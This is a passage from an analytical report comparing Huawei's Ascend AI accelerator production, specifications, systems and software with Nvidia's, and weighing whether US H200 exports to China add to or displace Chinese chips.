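Each Ascend 950 counts as half an H100-equivalent. The older 910C has no 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares its speed with the H100's on 16-bit numbers instead. Epoch AI's total implies that a 910C counts as about 0.8 H100-equivalents, more than the 950, because the 910C's dies are much larger.

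Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026. Most are far faster than an H100, so together they have the computing power of 23 million H100s. Nvidia will make almost four times as many chips as Huawei, and its chips will be six to seven times as fast on average. Huawei's chips will therefore have 3.8% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

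The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now looks doubtful. Epoch AI assumed that by the end of 2026 CXMT would be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month and XMC 3,000, and that a chip is finished five months after its memory wafer starts. Since Chinese HBM was still not in volume production in November, many of these chips may slip into 2027. If none were finished in 2026, Huawei's total would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's. An error in any one row changes the share by a percentage point or two at most, so the estimated share is more reliable than the counts of particular chips.

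The estimate covers only Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of the computing power that China produces, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, almost 5% of Nvidia's output. (Nvidia sells to the whole world, so this does not compare what Chinese and American companies have to work with.)

### Output with Chinese memory alone

About 43% of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 comes from chips that depend on foreign memory, the 910Cs and the 950DTs with smuggled HBM. Epoch AI therefore also modelled what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It used SemiAnalysis's forecasts that CXMT will start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumed Huawei would get 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese companies claim more of it. On these assumptions,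 Huawei's output would grow from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to almost a million in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output, which would approach 100 million.

That figure leaves out the 950PR, so it understates what Huawei can make without foreign parts. If Epoch AI is right about the 950PR's memory, Huawei could make 990,000 chips in 2026 with Chinese memory of any kind, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's published plans that it will keep using slower memory in later chips, though it could if the shortage lasts.

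Epoch AI then splits the gap in the HBM-only case into how much memory each company can use and how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as CXMT and XMC can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 CXMT's expansion and better yields would cut the memory ratio to 11, but improvements in Nvidia's chips would raise the computing power ratio to 9, leaving a gap of about 100 times. After that, more Chinese HBM would help Huawei less than it does now, because Huawei's weaker chips would waste much of the added memory's benefit.

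The 9 in that calculation depends on the Rubin Ultra, a chip that Nvidia has not finished designing. Early reports gave it a terabyte of memory, and later ones suggested as little as 192 gigabytes because Nvidia is short of HBM. Epoch AI assumed 256 gigabytes. If Nvidia went back to a terabyte, it would make about a quarter as many chips from the same memory, and the gap would shrink from 100 times to perhaps 25. The gap is also smaller in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. By that measure, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

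Smuggling would not close much of Huawei's production gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

Epoch AI has made only a rough calculation for 2030. Some analysts expect China to process 1.4 million memory wafers a month by then. Epoch AI generously assumes 2 million, with 30% going to HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Under those assumptions, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is 12% to 18% of what Nvidia would make in 2028, so Nvidia would remain far ahead even if its output did not grow between 2028 and 2030.

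People who fear Huawei's growth could point out that its projected output for 2030 is half to three quarters of everything Nvidia is making in 2026. This projection assumes that CXMT and its rivals solve their yield problems and that Huawei's 2030 chip, which has no published specifications, doubles its predecessor's speed on schedule. If both happen, Huawei will be a very large supplier by today's standards, even if it trails Nvidia by as much as Epoch AI expects.

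### How earlier forecasts turned out

The Commerce Department's projection to Congress of at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 was far too low. The market research firm IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of that year, according to Baptista and Pan in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who said at the time that the 200,000 figure was far off, estimated 805,000 for 2025, up from 507,000 in 2024. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025, but it takes many of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

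By December 2025, officials were greatly overestimating Huawei's output instead of underestimating it. They reportedly expected Huawei to make a few million 910Cs in 2026, and the H200 approval relied on that forecast. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 430,000, out of 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds.

Patel and colleagues were right that memory would hold Huawei back, and the shortage has since made chips more expensive. In September 2026 Reuters reported that Huawei and three smaller Chinese chipmakers had raised prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose. According to The Standard, HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. Also in September, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company could not make enough AI hardware to meet even Chinese demand, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*.

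But Patel and colleagues also predicted that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025, and that it could not reach a million without more foreign HBM. Huawei shipped far more chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to IDC, probably mainly because of the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory as a way around the HBM shortage but dismissed it as unsuitable for the leading language models. Chinese companies still bought the 950PR to run finished models. For chips with HBM, Epoch AI does estimate a small fall, from about 800,000 in 2025 to 750,000 in 2026.

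In September 2025, Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by MEXC News. By May 2026 its main product was the 950PR, with a target of 750,000, and it expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. It then moved the Ascend 960DT launch forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to Boursorama. This may only mean that newer chips replace the 950DT sooner, since an earlier launch does not give Huawei any more HBM.

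### Dies, chips and shipments

The Bloomberg report's figure of 1.6 million for Huawei's 2026 output refers to dies, including dies already in stock, according to MEXC News. That is enough for at most 800,000 two-die accelerators. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million refers to finished chips, which contain 3 million dies. That estimate is therefore nearly twice Huawei's plan, although the two would look almost equal if both figures were read as chips.

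Production also differs from shipments. Huawei can deliver a chip in January that it finished in December, or store dies for a year until it finds memory for them. The number of complete systems provides another check. Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) reported in September that customers had installed more than 1,000 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs, systems of up to 384 910Cs each. If all were full, they would hold about 384,000 accelerators. That fits Epoch AI's estimate of 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, since Huawei also sells the chip in smaller servers, but it would also fit a much lower estimate.

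The best recent evidence is IDC's count of shipments in China for January to June 2026, which Baptista and Pan report as 2.008 million accelerators. Nvidia shipped 678,000 (34%), 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000 (28%). To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half. That would be a large increase, but not an unusual one for Huawei. If its 2026 sales are spread over the year as they were in 2025, based on IDC's first-half figure and SemiAnalysis's total for that year, it will ship 1.4 million to 1.5 million.

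IDC's figure for Nvidia is harder to reconcile with Huang's remark in the spring that the company's Chinese share was zero. IDC did not specify which Nvidia chips it counted or whether it included smuggled ones. Huang may have meant only new sales of advanced chips that Washington licenses.

The brokerage Bernstein predicted that Nvidia's share would fall to about 8% in 2026 and Huawei's would rise to about 50%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). IDC's first-half figures were far from both predictions. Xu also believes that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in China, though he offered no data and said reliable figures on Nvidia's share were hard to get. By IDC's count, Ascend had not overtaken Nvidia by June, but Huawei was catching up quickly even before Nvidia halted its H200 shipments in November.

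IDC also measures market share by the number of chips, so a smuggled B300 and a weakened H20 would each count as one, although the B300 can do more than twenty times as many calculations per second.

### The other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei is one of eleven Chinese suppliers in IDC's data, and nine of them shipped more accelerators than they had a year earlier. The four largest after Huawei together had 19% of the market in the first half, or about 380,000 accelerators, two thirds as many as Huawei.

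- T-Head, the chip design unit of the online retailer Alibaba, had 7%, or about 140,000 chips.
- Cambricon, an independent designer whose accelerators are popular with ByteDance, had 5%, or about 100,000. Its revenue in the first half more than doubled to 6 billion yuan (about $890 million), according to Tom's Hardware.
- Kunlunxin, the chip business of the search company Baidu, had 4%, or about 80,000.
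- Hygon, which also makes server processors, had 3%, or about 60,000.

T-Head and Kunlunxin belong to groups that run large data centres, so they have a customer even when their chips are not the best on the market. Cambricon has to win orders from outside customers, and part of its growth came from Huawei's supply shortages. Bloomberg's sources said that buyers who could not get enough of Huawei's 910C chips in 2025 turned to Cambricon.

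Factories and memory limit how much these companies can add to China's output. SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class chips, so Cambricon and Huawei depend on the same production lines. T-Head and Cambricon also compete with Huawei for the same memory. Both are already testing CXMT's HBM3E and could put it in commercial products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

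Growth at Cambricon or T-Head can therefore reduce Huawei's output and leave the national total much the same. This is less true of chips with slower memory, because China makes plenty of it. Competition for dies may not last. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to move more of its production into its own plants, which would free SMIC's lines for Cambricon. CXMT, which is still struggling to make enough HBM for one group of chips, would then have to supply two larger groups.

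## How Huawei's chips, systems and software compare with Nvidia's

The officials who backed the H200 sales in December 2025 thought Huawei already had something comparable. Huawei makes no single chip as good as the H200. *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has conceded that its Ascend chips have less processing power than Nvidia's best accelerators. Huawei also sells machines that link hundreds or thousands of its weaker chips, and these come closer to Nvidia's. How close depends on whether they are used to run a finished model or train a new one, because the two tasks place different demands on a chip.

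### Chip against chip

The table compares three Huawei accelerators with four from Nvidia, including Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI. The 910C's speed follows from *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models*, a set of slides by a Huawei laboratory director (Tan, 2025). Rubin's figures come from TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 960DT e 980*, and the other memory figures come from Nvidia. A dash means no firm price is known.

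| Chip | Trillion operations per second | H100-equivalents | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 300 (8-bit) | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | – |
| Ascend 910C | 780 (16-bit) | 0.8 | 128 | 3.2 | – |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 (8-bit), 2,000 (4-bit) | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 | – |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 (8-bit), 2,000 (4-bit) | 0.5 | 144 | 4.0 | about $20,000 (assumed) |
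| Nvidia H200 | 2,000 (8-bit) | 1.0 | 141 | 4.8 | – |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 (4-bit) | 3.4 | 288 | 8.0 | about $40,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 (8-bit), 35,000 (4-bit) | 8.8 | 288 | 22 | – |

Nvidia's H200 is better than anything Huawei sells. It does twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as either version of the Ascend 950 and reads memory 20% faster than the 950DT. It beats the older 910C on every measure in the table. The gap is probably larger in practice. On paper, the 910C should reach about 80% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H200, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it delivered about 60%.

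The 950DT comes closest to the H200 when it runs models with 4-bit weights. The H200 has no faster mode for such short numbers, so it does about 2,000 trillion operations per second on them, the same as the 950DT. Developers increasingly release models in this form. DeepSeek V4, for example, mixes 4-bit and 8-bit weights, according to Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*. This may explain why a mainland Chinese outlet, cited in 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026), put the 950DT slightly ahead of the H200 at running models. But the outlet compared results from different tests, so its comparison shows at most that the two chips are roughly level at this task.

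Another Chinese company, Iluvatar CoreX, says its Tiangai 300 beats the H200 on selected measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026), but a maker can usually find some measure on which its chip wins. McGuire did not expect Huawei to beat the H200 until the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. Huawei has since moved the 960DT up to the first quarter of 2027 and gives its speed as 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to 李's *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (2026). That would let Huawei match the H200's arithmetic speed within months.

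Nvidia's newer chips are much further ahead. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire estimated that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as the best Chinese one and expected the gap to reach seventeen times by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic and expects a gap of about 17.5 times in 2027. McGuire's and Epoch's estimates are not independent, because both rely on specifications that Nvidia and Huawei publish. Both assumed that the Ascend 960 would arrive late in 2027. Nvidia's Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as the 950 but should be just under nine times as fast as the 960DT, so the gap will grow more slowly than these estimates suggest if Huawei keeps to its new, earlier date.

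The 950 has a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the 910C, which McGuire took as a sign of trouble at SMIC. He may be right about SMIC, but TPP exaggerates the decline. It gives more weight to operations on longer numbers, and the 910C's score comes from 16-bit arithmetic. The 910C has no native support for the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that newer models use, so the 950 should be faster on those models despite its smaller dies.

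The gap is smaller per dollar than per chip. At Epoch AI's prices, a B300 provides about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as a 950DT. Memory speed per dollar is equal, since the B300 costs twice as much and reads memory twice as fast. This relies on Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 for the 950DT, but Huawei has recently raised that chip's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If the old price was $20,000, the new one is $32,000, and the B300 offers 60% more memory speed per dollar.

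The specifications of the Ascend 950DT vary. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) found many variants of the Ascend 950, with different numbers of working cores and different memory. It explains that only a fraction of dies and memory stacks meet the target, so Huawei sorts both by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. Published figures for the 950DT's 8-bit speed range from 804 to 1,034 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI assumes that most of the 950DTs shipping in 2026 have 96 gigabytes of memory, a third less than the full version and much less than the H200.

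### Reading prompts and writing answers

Huawei made separate chips for prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the answer), the 950PR and the 950DT, because only decode has to read the model's weights again for every token. If the weights fill 100 gigabytes, a 10,000-token answer requires reading them 10,000 times, which would take the 950PR more than ten minutes and the 950DT about four. A 10,000-token prompt requires reading them only once, which would take the 950PR a sixteenth of a second.

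Operators generate answers for many users at once, so each reading of the model's weights serves all of them. Many models also read only part of their weights for each token. These mixture-of-experts models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Operators still need fast memory even with both methods. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell is much like the 950PR, with the same 4-bit speed and memory speed. Epoch AI thinks American AI companies may also be using it for prefill.

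The best public evidence of how the 950DT performs in practice comes from DeepSeek, which on 1 December 2026 published figures from its live service for the V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek compared the chip with an unnamed competitor, which *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) says is probably Nvidia's B200 or its GB200 version. At the afternoon peak, the median user of the Huawei machines waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received 138 tokens a second, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*. On the competitor, the figures were 205 milliseconds and 239 tokens a second.

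At off-peak prices, each 950DT earned about 118 yuan an hour, or 37% of the roughly 318 yuan that each competing chip earned. The 950DT has only about 18% to 23% of a B200's 8-bit arithmetic speed, but the earnings gap is smaller because much of the B200's arithmetic capacity sits idle during decode while it waits for memory, and its memory is only twice as fast as the 950DT's.

DeepSeek also published laboratory results, but as charts without the underlying numbers. A contributor to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 read the values off the charts for the article *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*. Both chips ran the same model with the same settings. The figures below are tokens written per second.

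| Users per chip | 950DT, total | B200, total | 950DT as share of B200 | 950DT, each user | B200, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% | 338 | 363 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% | 213 | 328 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% | 131 | 280 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% | 71 | 186 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% | 39 | 108 |

One contributor concludes that the gap between Huawei's chip and Nvidia's B200 depends on how many users the chip is serving, so a single ratio leaves out the most important condition. With eight users, neither chip is fully used, and good software can hide the difference between them. With 256 users, the B200 has enough work to use its extra arithmetic units.

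A company that runs such a service usually starts by choosing a speed for each user, and the 950DT looks worse when the chips are compared at the same speed. With 32 users, it gives each one 213 tokens a second. The B200 gives more than that with 64 users and a little less with 128, so it could serve about 100 users at that speed, three times as many. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* makes the same comparison and finds that the 950DT produces about 30% of a GB200's output. It reports a similar gap in prefill, 26,030 tokens a second against 77,740.

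On these figures, a Chinese company that wants to run finished models needs roughly three 950DTs to replace one B200. It is less clear whether the company would lose money. Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* points out that DeepSeek gave no figures for purchase prices, electricity or maintenance. At $20,000, a 950DT would cost half as much as a B300 and bring in a little over a third as much as a B200, an older and presumably cheaper chip. That comparison favours Nvidia, but Chinese companies cannot legally buy either Nvidia chip.

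### Linking weaker chips into larger machines

Nvidia and Huawei each use their fastest network to connect a group of chips, which can then act almost as one processor. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips in a single rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks.

Tan's slides show why American officials considered the two systems equal. The CloudMatrix does 300 quadrillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the NVL72 does 180 quadrillion. The CloudMatrix also has about twice the total memory speed and twice the total capacity of the links between chips. But an NVL72 of B200s reaches about 320 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and about 650 on 4-bit ones, while the 910C gains little from shorter formats. The two systems are therefore about level in the 8-bit arithmetic that most training uses, and Nvidia's is twice as fast in the 4-bit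 arithmetic increasingly used to run models for users.

Huawei needs 5.3 times as many chips to reach that performance. Wang of Hutong Research puts the price of a CloudMatrix at about $8 million, or about $21,000 for each accelerator, including its share of the network. Seventy-two B300s would cost about $2.9 million at Epoch AI's price, before the rack and cabling, and do several times as much 4-bit arithmetic as a CloudMatrix. Huawei's system makes sense for a customer who can't buy Nvidia's, but it uses up a lot of scarce chips.

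The CloudMatrix has an advantage in its network. Each chip can send 400 gigabytes a second to the others, even when all of them are sending at once. Nvidia's chips can send 900 gigabytes a second within a rack but only 100 outside it, according to Epoch AI. A job that needs 200 closely connected chips might therefore suit Huawei's design better.

This does not carry over to the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. Huawei cannot build a network that lets thousands of chips all communicate at full speed, so it arranges them in layers. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Huawei advertises about one terabyte a second in each direction per chip, but that is how fast a chip can put data onto the network. Data for a distant chip pass through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Huawei does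 not publish how much data one half of the machine can send to the other half at once, which would show how much the shared links limit communication.

In 4-bit arithmetic, 8,192 Ascend 950s match about 1,200 B300s, or 17 NVL72 racks. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire 2026 output of 950DTs would fill only 39 machines of that size. Xu said in September that SuperPoDs with the Ascend 950 were already in large-scale commercial use. But those with the 950DT, which he described as mainly for training, were still in testing, and he expected volume supply around the end of the year, 聯合新聞網 reported.

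Large groups of chips also take more space and electricity. Huawei's planned system of 15,488 Ascend 960s will fill 220 racks and about 2,200 square metres, according to *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (2026). Copper cables cannot carry fast signals very far, so Huawei joins its racks with optical links, which need power to convert signals into light and back. Its 4,096-chip Atlas 960E uses about 5,500 new optical units in place of about 48,000 conventional modules, which saves more than 550 kilowatts, according to Heute.at's *Huawei zeigt KI-Supercomputer mit 4.096 Prozessoren* (2026). That saving, about 134 watts per chip, is only part of the power that networking with conventional modules would use. Optical modules also fail, and Epoch AI expects a machine with tens of thousands of them to need more repairs than a single rack.

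Huawei's case for its training systems rests on the share of a cluster's computing capacity that does useful work. Its rotating chairman, Wang Tao, told the company's September 2026 conference that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in conventional clusters (杨, 2026, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*). Another Huawei executive said the new network raises the useful share from 20% to 35% in a cluster of 100,000 chips. With Ascend 960DTs, that would raise useful computing power from 40,000 to 70,000 quadrillion operations per second. Outsiders cannot yet check the claimed increase, and at least one of the comparisons Wang presented came from a simulation in Huawei's laboratory.

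Large groups of chips have already helped with mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek used to spread V4.1 Flash's experts over 32 Ascend chips and now spreads them over 64, TecnoAndroid reports, so each chip holds fewer experts and reads less from memory for each token. This and other software changes raised decode speed on a 950DT from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens a second. But according to DeepSeek's documentation, as quoted by 钛媒体, spreading the experts further only adds communication once memory is no longer the bottleneck.

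### The roadmap to 2030 and LogicFolding

Huawei has promised a new generation of chips every year. After the 960DT, the 960PR is due in the third quarter of 2027, the Ascend 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). If each generation doubles the computing power of the last, as Huawei plans, the 970 will do about 8,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, a little less than the 9,000 trillion of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

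Memory speed may improve faster. Huawei plans 14.4 terabytes a second for the 970, compared with 22 for Nvidia's Rubin. A leaked specification sheet of doubtful reliability gives the 980 as much as 38.4, according to TecnoAndroid. If the leak is right, Huawei would be designing chips mainly for decode, where the 950DT already does best for its size, and would need memory that no Chinese company can make today.

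Since SMIC's next process adds little density, Huawei's longer-term plan relies on LogicFolding, its name for stacking two or more layers of logic. Two layers fit twice as many transistors into the same area without shrinking them. A signal that once crossed the whole die can instead travel a short distance up to the next layer, which saves time and power. Huawei aims to use LogicFolding to reach the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

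Huawei is trying LogicFolding first on phones. Its 2026 Kirin processor folds part of its logic into two layers, and Huawei reports 54% higher density, 41% lower power use and a 13% higher top speed. It plans to release the first Ascend chip that uses LogicFolding, the 990, in 2030.

Huawei plans to practise stacking dies on several generations of phones before it stacks them in AI chips, which have larger dies and give off more heat. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the stacks would work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and just over 1% of stacks. For 400-square-millimetre dies, the size in the Ascend 950, the same arithmetic gives 35% for a single die and about 12% for a stack. Testing dies before joining them can reduce the loss, but the joining sometimes fails too.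 Stacked layers are also harder to cool, and an Ascend gives off hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor.

Nvidia also expects to stack logic in its Feynman generation, which should begin shipping in 2028 on a 1.6-nanometre process. Its chips would then have nearly four times as many transistors per unit of area as Huawei's, up from twice as many today. Even if Huawei meets its 2031 target, Epoch AI expects a folded chip to use more power and cost more than an ordinary 1.4-nanometre one.

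### CUDA, CANN and the problem of training

Good software can make the same chip several times faster. On one of Nvidia's Blackwell systems, one popular program for running models produced 9,228 tokens a second per chip and another produced 1,920, with each user receiving tokens at the same rate, according to measurements that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia's CUDA software has a long head start in this kind of tuning, because Huawei released its counterpart, CANN, in 2018, eleven years after CUDA.

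The best-known test of CANN is DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model, R2, on Ascend. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Training is much harder for a system than inference because thousands of chips must stay synchronized for weeks, and a single faulty link or badly written routine can delay all of them. If a server fails during inference, the operator can send the request to another.

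Most of the progress since then has been in inference. Tom's Hardware reported that in autumn 2025 Huawei's engineers quickly got DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp model running on CANN, and that Cambricon and Hygon did the same on their own chips. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei demonstrated support on the first day. Shan and colleagues found that two widely used open-source programs also ran V4 on Nvidia chips from the first day, mostly without trouble. On an accelerator from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, the model at first produced only one or two tokens a second for each user. AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster in 26 days without changing the hardware. CUDA's lead therefore comes partly from developers doing this work for Nvidia chips first, and a determined team can close much of the gap on a particular model.

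DeepSeek became that team for Ascend. On 30 September it published Ascend versions of six of its basic software tools, for jobs such as matrix multiplication and communication between chips. In late November it reported that its routine for attention, the step in which a model weighs the earlier tokens against one another, used 98.5% of the available arithmetic capacity in prefill and 86.1% in decode. On 1 December it released DeepInfer, the program that serves V4.1 Flash to users. The analyst Liu Dingding told the state newspaper Global Times that anyone can use the code and that smaller companies no longer have to do the low-level tuning themselves (*Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). DeepInfer also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek has not given up CUDA.

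Developers have reported less about training. In January 2026 the Beijing company Zhipu AI said it had trained GLM-Image, a model that generates pictures, on Ascend chips from start to finish. That shows that complete training runs are possible, but image models are far smaller than leading language models such as DeepSeek V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Huawei has trained its own Pangu models, but Shan and Patel say it has no leading AI company of its own to prove that its chips can train or run the best models. According to The Straits Times, DeepSeek and its closest Chinese competitors still train mostly on Nvidia chips but use more Chinese chips to run the finished models. DeepSeek also plans to use at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs to run models at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

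Analysts disagree about how good Huawei's software is. Epoch AI judges CANN to be years behind CUDA. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. They were writing about DeepSeek, whose engineers can write their own routines when Huawei's are missing, while Epoch AI was judging the platform as a whole. The wider developer community still appears small, going by Huawei's own numbers. Wang Tao said in September that CANN had more than 5,000 monthly active developers, 61% of them from outside the company, 李 reported. Nvidia counts millions of CUDA developers, though its figure is not limited to those active in a given month.

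More users could help improve CANN in ways that Huawei's engineers could not easily manage alone. An AI company that pushes a chip to its limits discovers which routines are slow and where memory runs out. Huawei can fix those faults, and it learns what the next models will need before it settles the design of its next chip. Better chips then let the AI company train better models, which expose new faults. Nvidia built much of its lead this way with American AI companies. Epoch AI thinks Chinese companies could be even more useful to Huawei, because they are short of chips and publish much of what they write. The Ascend 950 should also make it easier for them to switch, because its hardware supports CUDA's style of programming.

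DeepSeek's tools nearly tripled the output of a Huawei chip that was already on sale, which is the strongest technical support for Huang's claim that customers make Huawei better. Customers' work has not yet clearly made Huawei's chips better for training leading models. According to 赵, several sources say that DeepSeek will train its next generation of models on the next Ascend chip, which would show whether CANN can now support such training, as it failed to do with R2.

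## Whether American chips would replace Chinese ones or add to them

Factory capacity is fixed within a single year, so Huawei's output is limited by demand or by what its suppliers can make, whichever is lower. If buyers are already waiting for Ascend chips, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power and Huawei still sells everything it makes. If there is no backlog, the H200 replaces a Huawei sale and China's total computing power stays the same.

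Displacement is the share of imported computing power that replaces Chinese chips in this way. It depends on how large the queue of unfilled orders is compared with the shipment. If Huawei has unfilled orders worth 300,000 H100-equivalents, imported H200s take its customers only once their total computing power exceeds that amount.

### An example with the chips in Hong Kong

In early November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Those chips equal about 600,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI estimates Huawei's whole 2026 output at about 880,000. The table shows, in H100-equivalents, what would have happened if all the stored chips had entered China during the year. It uses Huawei to represent all Chinese chipmakers.

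| Displacement | Orders Huawei could not fill | Gain to China | Loss to Huawei | Huawei's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600,000 or more | 600,000 | none | 880,000 |
| One half | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 (34%) | 580,000 |
| 1 | none | none | 600,000 (68%) | 280,000 |

If American chips had replaced no Huawei chips (a displacement of 0), China would have had 1.48 million H100-equivalents from the two sources, 68% more than from Huawei alone. If they had replaced Huawei chips with the same total computing power (a displacement of 1), Huawei would have lost orders for about a million of its 1.5 million chips.

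Small shipments therefore tend to add to China's computing power, and only large ones take much business from Huawei. This is a problem for Washington's policy of capping sales, because a lower cap limits China's gain in computing power but also makes the chips less likely to replace Huawei's. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January rule, with its cap at half of American volume, could allow up to a million chips. Flooding the market, which officials considered in December 2025, could cut Huawei's output, but only after American chips had met the demand that Huawei cannot supply.

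Imports could also lower Huawei's prices, but that would not change how many chips China has in the first year.

### Signs that buyers are queuing

The Straits Times reported waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, which suggests that demand exceeds supply. SMIC's use of 98% of its capacity is weaker evidence, because accelerators take up a small part of its production lines. Kiến Thức reported that Huawei's Eric Xu gave the shortage as the reason Huawei plans no large exports. Xu has an interest in making his products sound popular, but a company with chips to spare would be unlikely to turn foreign customers away.

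Prices also suggest that American chips would mostly add to Chinese ones. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on mainland China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. That is roughly $112,000 for each chip and its share of the server. An Ascend 950DT, which has half the arithmetic speed and reads memory almost as fast, may cost about $32,000 even after Huawei's price rise. Buyers who pay so much more for an H200 either cannot get the Ascend or do not see it as a substitute, so an extra H200 takes little business from Huawei.

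American licence records also suggest a long queue of Chinese buyers. Chipmakers asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to Chinese customers between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. These requests overstate demand if customers placed the same order with two suppliers. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that ByteDance and Tencent each had approval for 75,000 chips from Nvidia and a similar number from AMD. But even if only half of the 3.4 million reflect real demand, those chips would have about twice the computing power of everything Huawei will make in 2026.

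### The sellers' evidence

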